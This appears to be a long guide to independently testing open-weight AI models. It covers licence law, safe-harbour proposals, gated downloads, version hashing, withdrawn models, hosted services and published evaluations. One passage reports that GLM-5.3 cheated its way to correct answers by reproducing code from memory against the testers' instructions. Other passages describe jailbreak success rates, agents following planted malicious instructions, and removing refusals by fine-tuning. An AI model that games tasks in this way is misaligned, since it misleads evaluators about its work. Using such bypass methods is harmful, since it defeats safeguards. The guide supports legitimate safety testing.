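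It is hard to tell whether copyright law pre-empts Meta's ban on removing safety measures. When the ban stops someone from fine-tuning a model, it controls altered versions, which is one of the rights that copyright grants. This favours pre-emption. But the ban is meant to prevent harm rather than to protect Meta's sales, which favours enforcement. The result could depend on which court hears the case.

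A tester cannot be sure what will happen to her if she breaks a clause, even if Henderson and Lemley are right that it is probably unenforceable. They cite no court ruling on whether copyright protects model weights, and a judge might find enough human creativity in the many decisions that go into training a model. Their argument is also mostly about American law. The European Union gives the makers of some databases a separate right that the United States lacks, and a European court would not apply the American rules on pre-emption.

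A developer can also deter people without winning in court. Defending even a weak claim costs money, and a university may stop a project as soon as a lawyer's letter arrives. While researchers were testing whether its model copied protected works, Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The company removed the sentence after researchers complained that it discouraged their work. Henderson and Lemley mention no lawsuit brought under it.

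However, developers have good reasons not to sue. Many have trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes apparently against those sites' terms, so they don't want judges to enforce such terms strictly. If they sued and lost, the ruling could make their own terms harder to enforce against everybody. It is also unclear what Meta could recover from an academic who published a table of failure rates, since it would have to show what her breach of contract had cost it.

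This suggests that a tester who breaks a model licence for research is unlikely to be sued, but that nobody can promise she would win if she were. A scholar working alone may accept that risk more readily than her university's lawyer would.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that developers remove this uncertainty themselves. The current idea of a safe harbour for AI testers comes from that paper, although it borrows from earlier schemes for computer security and social media research. The group compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere.

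Several of the companies already promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. But the promises generally didn't cover tests for harmful model behaviour, such as producing hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its promise to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, although the authors thought the promise's exact scope was still unclear.

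The companies also said little about how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation for enforcement decisions, and there was evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The paper says that fear of suspension leads researchers to delay studies, choose milder subjects, or share results only with close contacts. Its evidence for this is weaker than its comparison of policies, because it comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors point out that this leaves out people who were put off testing altogether. The people consulted also had a direct interest in the reform. Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney for visual plagiarism, and Henderson are both among the authors, so the two main works on these risks are not fully independent of each other.

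Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue a researcher who tests in good faith and follows published rules. The developer would treat her testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. She would have to respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the developer later accused her of bad faith, it could not decide the question on its own.

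The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' access. A developer that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, which is often enough to end the study. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a fair appeal afterwards and restore accounts they had closed by mistake.

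Someone who downloads a model has little use for the technical safe harbour, because she doesn't need an account to keep testing. The legal safe harbour could help her a great deal. If Meta adopted it for Llama 4, the researcher could fine-tune the refusals away without breaking Meta's terms, as long as she followed the safe harbour's rules. The proposal wouldn't cover uploading the altered model, because it protects research, not distribution.

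In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed a safe harbor to American policymakers. They argued that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for people who study AI safety.

### Promises that exist now

The closest thing to an industry standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026. HackerOne runs programmes in which businesses pay outsiders to report security flaws. The safe harbour is a standard statement that organisations can adopt to authorise and protect people who test their AI systems. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the statement was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and the company's existing safe harbour for security research.

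Such a statement protects a tester only from the organisation that adopts it. HackerOne describes its security version as a declaration that research is protected from legal action "by them", meaning the organisation concerned. If a developer adopts the AI version, a tester who downloaded its model should check whether the statement covers downloaded copies or only systems the developer runs, and whether it waives the model licence. If she is testing a derivative model, she may need promises from both the original developer and the person who altered it.

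Developers' own promises to protect testers often fit downloaded models poorly. IBM's promise (IBM, 2025), for example, covers people who access a computer to test for a security flaw. A researcher who runs one of IBM's Granite models on her laptop is accessing only her own computer, and a biased answer may not count as a security flaw. This hardly matters in practice, because IBM releases its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which already lets her do the test. OpenAI invites people to report flaws they discover "in our systems", but a copy of a model on somebody else's computer isn't obviously one of OpenAI's systems.

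Developers make a broader promise when they sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They agree to give some independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public, threaten the developer or ignore its disclosure procedure. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

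The code treats public release of the weights as one way of giving evaluators access. A tester who downloads a model from a developer that has signed the code can therefore reasonably argue that the promise covers her, although it is unclear whether the code counts everyone who downloads a model as an evaluator. The chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk under EU law, which excludes nearly all models on a hub. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so the promise doesn't protect a researcher who tests Llama 4.

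A tester has even less protection under state law in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but not outside testers.

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, could make some tests riskier. It requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden marks into the content their systems produce. The Act's main duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to Henderson and Lemley, if a provider learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add these marks, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system. If a tester disables the marks in a licensed image model to see how easily others could, the provider may have to end her licence even if it would prefer to let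 her continue.

### When the law forbids the test itself

None of these promises protects a tester who checks whether an image model can produce sexual images of children, because the test itself may create illegal material. US federal law bans producing or possessing computer-generated images of this kind that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, with no exception for researchers. The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't apply, because it covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

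Testers who obey the law therefore cannot check directly whether a model's safeguards work, even though people who want to abuse the model can discover what it produces. Longpre and colleagues recognised that a company's promise could not solve this, and asked governments for clear rules and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing.

Making a child sexual abuse image is a crime in the United Kingdom even if a computer generates it. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The authorisation would come with conditions on how the testers handled anything a model generated.

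A body authorised this way could still be independent of the developer, since the government would choose it. It could test a model downloaded from a hub without asking the developer. But only authorised testers would be protected, so a university researcher who ran the same test on her own initiative would still be committing a crime. If she suspected that a model on a hub could make such images, she would have to report it to an authorised body and leave the test to them.

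## Getting a copy of the model and keeping it

Developers sometimes withdraw models that other people are still testing, so a tester should collect everything she needs at the start. If the model is gated, she first requests access. She then notes the exact version, downloads it, checks that the files arrived intact, and stores a copy somewhere the hosting platform doesn't control. She saves the licence and the model card on the same day.

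### Requesting access to a gated model

To download a gated model from Hugging Face, users must log in and submit a request form in a browser, which gives the uploader their username and email address. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the uploader can also ask for their employer, country and intended use, and require them to tick a box accepting conditions. The uploader can download a list of everyone who has applied, including their profile names, email addresses and request times. A developer can therefore learn who plans to test its model before the test begins.

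Approval is automatic by default, so a researcher can download the files as soon as she submits the form. If the uploader has chosen manual approval, she has to wait for a decision. Access goes to individual users, never to organisations, so each colleague who downloads the model needs separate approval. With either kind of approval, the uploader can block a user later without warning.

An uploader who rejects a request can give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't have to, and the applicant cannot apply again. Companies can also group their models and decide on access to all of them at once (Hugging Face, *Gating Group Collections*), so one refusal may shut a tester out of the whole group.

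Several people have complained on Hugging Face's forum about access to Meta's Llama models. In *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a self-taught student in France reported that Meta had rejected every request for Llama 3 and 3.1, one in under 30 seconds. The student found no explanation and no way to appeal, and continued the course with a Qwen model. *Hugging Face Gated Community* describes another refusal by Meta and gives the reason as "unknown". Shao, an academic user, reported in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face* that Meta had granted approval through its own website, but Shao still could not download the files from Hugging Face.

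Only people with a problem write such posts, so the posts don't show how often Meta refuses access. None of these users said Meta had refused them because they planned to do safety research. But their accounts suggest that a tester refused for that reason would have trouble learning why.

### When a developer approves its own testers

A developer that approves access requests by hand has a conflict of interest when an applicant wants to look for faults in its model. It can reject a known critic and approve someone friendlier, and because it doesn't have to give a reason, the critic can't prove why they were rejected. It could also add conditions to the request form that make it harder to publish. The published studies would then come only from people the developer had approved.

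There are good reasons for gating too. Some models are dangerous if misused, and Hugging Face may ask an uploader to gate a model that users have flagged as high-risk. A developer may be legally required to screen who receives its files, or may want researchers to examine an early version before it releases the model widely. Hugging Face's demonstration page *Request access to My-Gated-Model* shows how a developer could give access only to trained researchers by requiring a certificate in research ethics.

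A requirement like that is much fairer to a critic than an unexplained decision, because she can tell in advance whether she meets it and someone other than the developer issues the certificate. Developers could reduce the conflict further by giving reasons for refusals, or by letting universities approve researchers, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for accounts on closed services. Automatic approval causes much less trouble, since everyone who fills in the form gets the files.

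Gates also keep out fewer people than they seem to. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user told another, who was waiting for access to several Llama models, that uploaders such as Unsloth offered ungated copies. Anyone who wants to misuse a popular model can download one of these. A tester can too, but Meta's licence still applies to her, and she has to check that nobody has altered the copy. A gate on a popular model therefore mostly hinders people who are careful about permission. Gates protect better against misuse when a model is new and nobody has copied it yet, but they also give the developer more power over its testers in that period.

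### Limits by region

The EU exclusion in the Llama 4 licence continues an earlier Meta policy. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* links this policy to a 2024 dispute in which data-protection authorities in 11 member states objected to Meta's plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta didn't plan a similar restriction for the United Kingdom, even though British data-protection law is nearly identical to the EU's.

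Hugging Face lets the uploader of a gated model block visitors whose IP addresses are in the EU. Meta's licence depends instead on where the user is domiciled, so an American at a conference in Berlin could find the download blocked even though the licence allows her to use the model. A French researcher visiting Boston could download the model without being licensed to use it.

Testers in China have a bigger problem because the country has banned Hugging Face itself, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The best-known Chinese alternative is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. Like Hugging Face, it offers model repositories with version histories, datasets, browser demos and a download tool. Many Chinese developers publish on both hubs, so testers elsewhere can also try ModelScope when a model disappears from Hugging Face. ModelScope has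 its own terms, which testers need to read before relying on it.

### Downloading one exact version

An uploader can change the files in a repository at any time, and Hugging Face's tools download the latest version unless the user specifies another. So if one tester runs a script in March and another runs it in June, they may test different models under the same name.

Each saved state of a repository has a commit hash, a string of 40 letters and digits that identifies it. The label "main", which the tools use by default, points to whichever commit is newest. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, a tester who wants a particular commit must give the whole hash. The hub's web pages often show only the first seven characters, which won't work.

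A tester should download the whole repository in one go. As a reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains, Hugging Face's snapshot function looks up the commit once and takes every file from it, but downloads of single files don't always do this. If she fetches files one by one and the uploader changes the repository halfway through, she could end up with a mixture of two versions.

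Where she saves the files also matters. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a default storage area where each file's path includes the full commit hash. If she chooses her own folder, the path doesn't include the hash, and running the same command again later can replace the files she tested with newer ones unless the command names the commit.

The same tool can list a repository's files without downloading them. For GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, it lists 26 files, including the same weights in several formats and two versions at reduced numerical precision. A model can give slightly different answers at different precisions, so a tester needs to record both the repository and the file she loaded.

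### Checking and storing the files

To check a download, she computes a hash of each file and compares it with the one the hub reports. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The hub uses SHA-256 for large files, which include the weights of most models, and Git's version of SHA-1 for small ones (Hugging Face's *Downloading files* gives the rule). Most computers come with a tool for SHA-256. For the small files she should use Git's own command, because Git adds a short header before it calculates the hash, so an ordinary SHA-1 tool will give a different result.

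If the hashes match, the researcher has the file the uploader posted, but she still doesn't know whether the uploader described it honestly. Someone who reposts a Llama model, for example, may have trained it further. To rule that out, she would have to compare its hashes with those of Meta's official files. If Meta has refused her access, she may need to ask an approved user for those hashes.

She should record file hashes even if she already has the commit hash. The commit hash identifies a version only within one repository, so it stops being useful when that repository disappears. If someone uploads the same weights elsewhere on Hugging Face or to ModelScope, the new repository will normally have different commit hashes, but the SHA-256 of each unaltered weights file will be the same.

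A researcher should keep at least one copy on a disk or server that she or her university controls, not only in a private repository on Hugging Face. Storage is cheap for smaller models. The whole repository for Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model, took up 36.3 gigabytes, according to Stability AI's *stabilityai/stable-diffusion-2-1*. The largest language models need many times that much space.

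A full download includes the model card, if the repository has one. It usually also includes the conditions on the request form, because uploaders write those into the card's settings. It may leave out a licence or use policy that the card only links to, so she should save dated copies of those pages separately. She can't rely on copies that other people upload later to preserve any of this. For example, a repository from the uploader webui has the same name as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.1 but no model card.

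### When developers withdraw their models

Runway, an AI company in New York, hosted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. The model's makers had trained it using LAION, an index of online images in which Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse material. The Stanford group had also called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of its members, David Thiel, wanted developers to withdraw such models.

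Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. But ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still available. AI safety experts who had questioned companies about the model wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the removal came "seemingly in response to our questions". The timing fits their account but doesn't prove it. Either way, testers would be wise to download a model before questioning its developer about it.

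The removal broke software that fetched the model from its old address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others to switch to something else. In 2025, the user aki0327 wrote in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that they wanted to train the model further but could neither download it nor read its licence. Someone replied that another repository had "the same content".

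That repository belongs to an organisation with one member, who last updated it nine days after Runway removed the model. By November 2025, its Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5 community*, showed 2.36 million downloads. The withdrawal evidently did little to limit access to the model, but it made older studies harder to check. Unless the original researchers recorded the hashes, anyone repeating a study with this copy has to rely on the uploader's claim that the files are the same.

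Microsoft withdrew a language model, WizardLM-2, within hours of releasing it in April 2024. Android Authority reported that the model's developers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (abusive or hateful output) and promised to complete it quickly. Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

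OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had a copy of WizardLM-2 and had put it on its service before Microsoft withdrew it. It then published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which gave the public results from outside Microsoft for the kind of test Microsoft had skipped. However, OctoAI was not an independent tester, because it was hosting the model and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

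Microsoft did something similar in 2025 with VibeVoice, a system that turns text into long recordings of speech. It released VibeVoice in August and on 4 September deleted a version with 7 billion parameters from Hugging Face, along with the code on GitHub. This timeline comes from a user who saved both and posted the code as a package on PyPI (2025), the main index of Python software. A day later Microsoft restored the GitHub page without the code, saying it had disabled the repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". In a later version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) dropped that condition and said it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways it had not intended.

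Stability AI's repository for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still online in late September 2025 but later returned an error. Visitors couldn't tell whether the company had deleted it or made it private. At least one person was midway through a project that needed an earlier model in the series, which had also disappeared.

Other users had saved copies of all these models, but the models were popular or in the news. A tester can't count on others having saved a model with a few dozen downloads. If she finds a serious fault in such a model and the developer deletes it, her copy may be the only one left outside the company.

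### Whether a tester may keep or share a withdrawn model

Deleting a repository doesn't normally cancel the licences of people who have already downloaded the model. Under Apache 2.0 or an OpenRAIL licence, a tester can therefore keep a withdrawn model and pass it on under the same terms. Runway's repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an OpenRAIL licence. *Delete* (Juno360219, 2023), a saved discussion page, still shows the licence label, but a tester who kept a copy of the licence doesn't have to search for such evidence.

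A tester can also keep her copy of a Llama model unless Meta ends the licence over a breach, in which case she has to delete the copy. A tester who has trained away the model's refusals is therefore more likely to have to delete her copy than one who has only asked the model questions.

Other licences allow research but forbid sharing the model. A tester can keep her copy under such a licence, but if the developer withdraws the model, she can't send it to someone who wants to check her work. The licence may allow her to let that person run tests on her machine. If the model never had a licence, her rights were unclear from the start. Hugging Face says that when it closes an uploader's account, it won't delete copies other users have made.

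A licence cannot make it legal to keep a file that is illegal to possess. If a developer withdrew a model for legal reasons, a tester should ask a lawyer before sharing it.

### A record that lets someone else repeat the test

If a research paper names only "Llama 3.1" or "Stable Diffusion 1.5", readers can't tell which files the researchers used. The details below fit on one page, and testers can publish most of them even when they can't share the model.

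| What to record | Why another person needs it |
|---|---|
| The hub, the uploader's name and the repository's name | To tell the official model from copies with similar names |
| The full commit hash and the date of download | To fetch the same version while the repository still exists |
| The name and SHA-256 hash of each weights file | To recognise the same weights in another repository after a withdrawal |
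| The hashes of the smaller files, such as the settings and the files that break text into pieces | To notice changes that alter the answers even when the weights are the same |
| Dated copies of the model card, the licence, any use policy and the conditions on the request form | To see what the developer claimed and what it allowed at the time |
| How the tester got access, and any conditions she accepted | To judge whether the developer could influence who ran the test |
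| Where she keeps her copy, and whether she may share it | To know whom to ask if no public copy is left |

Someone who wants to repeat the test would first try the original repository at the recorded commit. If that is gone, she can search for other copies and compare their hashes with the recorded ones. If none match, she has to ask the original tester for the files. If the licence forbids sharing them and the developer won't restore the model, she can't repeat the test on the same model, and any other version may behave differently.

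## Running the tests on one's own machines or through a hosted service

A tester can run an open-weight model herself or send prompts to an inference provider that hosts it. Using a provider saves her the cost of powerful hardware, but the provider can limit or end her testing, as the developer of a closed model can. The provider may also be running a model that differs slightly from the files on the hub.

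| | Running her own copy | Using a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| What she pays for | Hardware, or rented time on someone else's | The amount of text that goes in and comes out |
| Which tests she can run | All of them, including those that need the weights | Mostly those that need only the model's answers |
| Whose rules apply | The model licence, the law, and the terms of any company that rents her a server | The model licence, the law and the provider's terms |
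| What her result describes | The files whose hashes she recorded | The service on the days she used it |

Few testers own hardware that can run the largest models, so many rent a server from a cloud company. They still control the software and the weights, but they must also follow the cloud company's terms.

### What each route costs

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, needs about 60 gigabytes just to load. At 8-bit precision it needs half that. A good laptop can run a model with a few billion parameters, but the largest models need several data-centre chips. Someone who rents those chips by the hour pays for them even when they are idle.

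Inference providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. In spring 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At those prices, a tester who sent 3,000 prompts of 200 tokens each and got 500-token answers would pay about $6. If the model reasoned at length before answering and produced 5,000 tokens each time, the tester would pay about $53.

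Tests of agents, in which a model works through a long task with software tools, use far more text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to attack a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one attempt at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts, the number AISI used for each model, would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with V4 Pro.

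A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap test, because some models use more tokens than others to solve the same problem. On the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to 41 per cent more expensive.

Sending a few thousand questions to a large model usually costs much less through a hosted service than on a rented server. Running one's own copy saves money mainly when the model is small or the tester can keep the hardware busy. Most testers who run large models themselves do so for other reasons, such as needing the weights or wanting to know exactly what they tested.

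### What providers allow

An inference provider's rules often forbid what a red-teamer does.

Amazon's hosted service, Bedrock, runs Llama and other open-weight models. In 2025, Amazon's responsible-AI policy forbade customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters or prompting a model to break Amazon's policies, and the clause made no exception for research. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has a similar ban, but Google says it may make exceptions for scientific work or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Neither company gives red-teamers permission in advance, though they have better grounds for asking Google. Both policies allow milder tests, such as measuring how often a model invents facts.

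With any other provider, a tester should find out whether its ban on circumvention covers refusals trained into the model or only the filters the provider has added. She should also check whether its rules on harmful output have an exception for research, whether it limits the publication of benchmark results, and how much notice it gives before closing an account.

If the answers are unclear, she should write to the provider before she starts. The letter should give the account, the model, the dates and the rough number of prompts. Automatic monitoring can't easily distinguish a red-teamer from a customer who wants the forbidden answer, because they may send the same prompts. A provider can waive only its own rules, so Meta's ban on removing safety measures would still apply to a Llama model.

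Filters can block legitimate requests. After an attack on its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

### What outsiders have found with downloaded weights

CAISI describes its method in enough detail for others to copy much of it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, sending nothing to Z.ai's service or any other provider's. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published results and got matching scores.

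One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the points, compared with 38.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected users.

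The evaluators also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the evaluators added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). But it never refused to work on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but don't mention any intent to harm. A tester who had used only the malicious requests would have thought the model was much more cautious than it is.

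These tests measured how the published model responds to prompts. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals trained away, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud-based chips. DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, some of them not public, and put the gap at about eight months. It had committed to these benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, whereas DeepSeek was free to choose which scores to publish.

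An earlier evaluation by CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, covered the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.

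The evaluators ran the DeepSeek weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. They found that DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent of those in English, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. If they had used DeepSeek's own service, the slant might have come from the company filtering or editing the answers. Because they ran the weights themselves, it must have come from the model.

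CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but it had an interest in the outcome. NIST's announcement of the 2025 results quotes the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates". Anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and run the public benchmarks, though not the private ones.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI does not say whether it used the weights or a hosted service for that test, but it refers readers to the method of its DeepSeek evaluation, so it probably used the weights.

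AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated company network, which requires 32 steps to take over, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

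AISI didn't use the developers' own services for these tests, but it doesn't make clear whether it ran the weights itself or paid another provider. Its five-month estimate for V4 Pro is compatible with CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI's also covers software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic then tested it. The model built complete attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 (14 per cent). A difference of six successes could easily be chance, so this test doesn't show which model is better at the task.

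Anthropic's researchers had the weights for at least part of this work, because they made an altered copy that refused less often. Press reports leave it unclear whether the 410 attempts also used downloaded weights or went through Z.ai's service. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

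Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has restricted access to Mythos, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but other evaluators broadly support its findings on what GLM-5.3 can do. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview came out in April, four months before GLM-5.3, so the two estimates agree.

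The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 using the official weights published by Z.ai (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. In separate tests, it reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which the researchers had told it not to do. According to The Straits Times, Irregular warned that a test that counts only successes would miss this rule-breaking.

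### Testing before the weights are out

Some developers offer a model through their own service before they publish its weights. During that period, outsiders can test it only through the service or by invitation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so the two institutes almost certainly used a hosted copy.

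They ran only some of their tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", so their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

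Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it worked on safety and security, and gave controlled access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such delays can be sensible, but they mean that the developer or its chosen partners produce most of the findings in the early period, when public interest is greatest. A tester who waits for the weights can test more thoroughly, but fewer people may notice the results.

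### When a service runs a different model

A provider may offer a model under its published name but change the model or how it runs. It can save money by quantising the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. It can also add a filter, insert hidden instructions before the user's prompt, or choose settings that make the answers more or less varied. Most of these changes are legitimate, but the provider may not tell customers about them.

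Small changes in how a model is run can affect its test results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. CAISI warns that tests through a hosted service may give different results from its own, especially for security and safeguards.

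*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to check whether a service is running the published version of a model. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the published weights, and collects several answers from each. If the service is running the same model, its answers should resemble the copy's about as closely as they resemble each other. A statistical test shows whether any difference is larger than chance would explain.

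"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports that its best test, with an average of ten answers per prompt, had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it would detect a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024 the test was applied to 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints, or 35 per cent, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

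The real number could be higher, since the test misses some alterations. It could also be slightly lower, because at the usual 5 per cent threshold the test would wrongly flag one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints. A difference doesn't prove that the provider was cheating or that its answers were worse. The figure is two years old and covers only Llama models, so a tester can't use it to judge how common the problem is today, but it does show that she shouldn't assume a match.

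Providers that want to hide a substitution are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several checks against simulated providers of this kind. Checks based only on the text of the answers had trouble detecting subtle changes, such as quantisation or sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each possible word worked better, but many services don't return those probabilities.

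All these comparisons require running a trustworthy copy of the model, which a tester may have chosen a hosted service to avoid. She could rent a server for a day, run the model files she has recorded on a few dozen prompts, and compare the answers with those from the service. She should repeat the comparison at the end of the study, since the provider could change the model in between. CAISI's method of repeating a developer's published benchmark is easier, but it is designed to catch a faulty setup. A service could match the published model's mathematics scores and still refuse requests more often.

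If she can't make the comparison, she should describe her results as findings about that provider's service. Users of that service may find those results more useful than a test of the raw weights, because they show what a customer gets.

### What an interrupted test can show

Suppose a tester plans to send 3,000 prompts to a hosted model to measure how often it gives dangerous advice. The provider suspends her account after 300, none of which produced dangerous advice. She can report that result, but she can claim much less than she had planned.

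If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which all *n* trials would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million requests at that rate |
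|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 49,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember. She needs about ten times as many trials to make the bound ten times tighter. Because of the suspension, she can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, when she had hoped to say that it was below 0.1 per cent.

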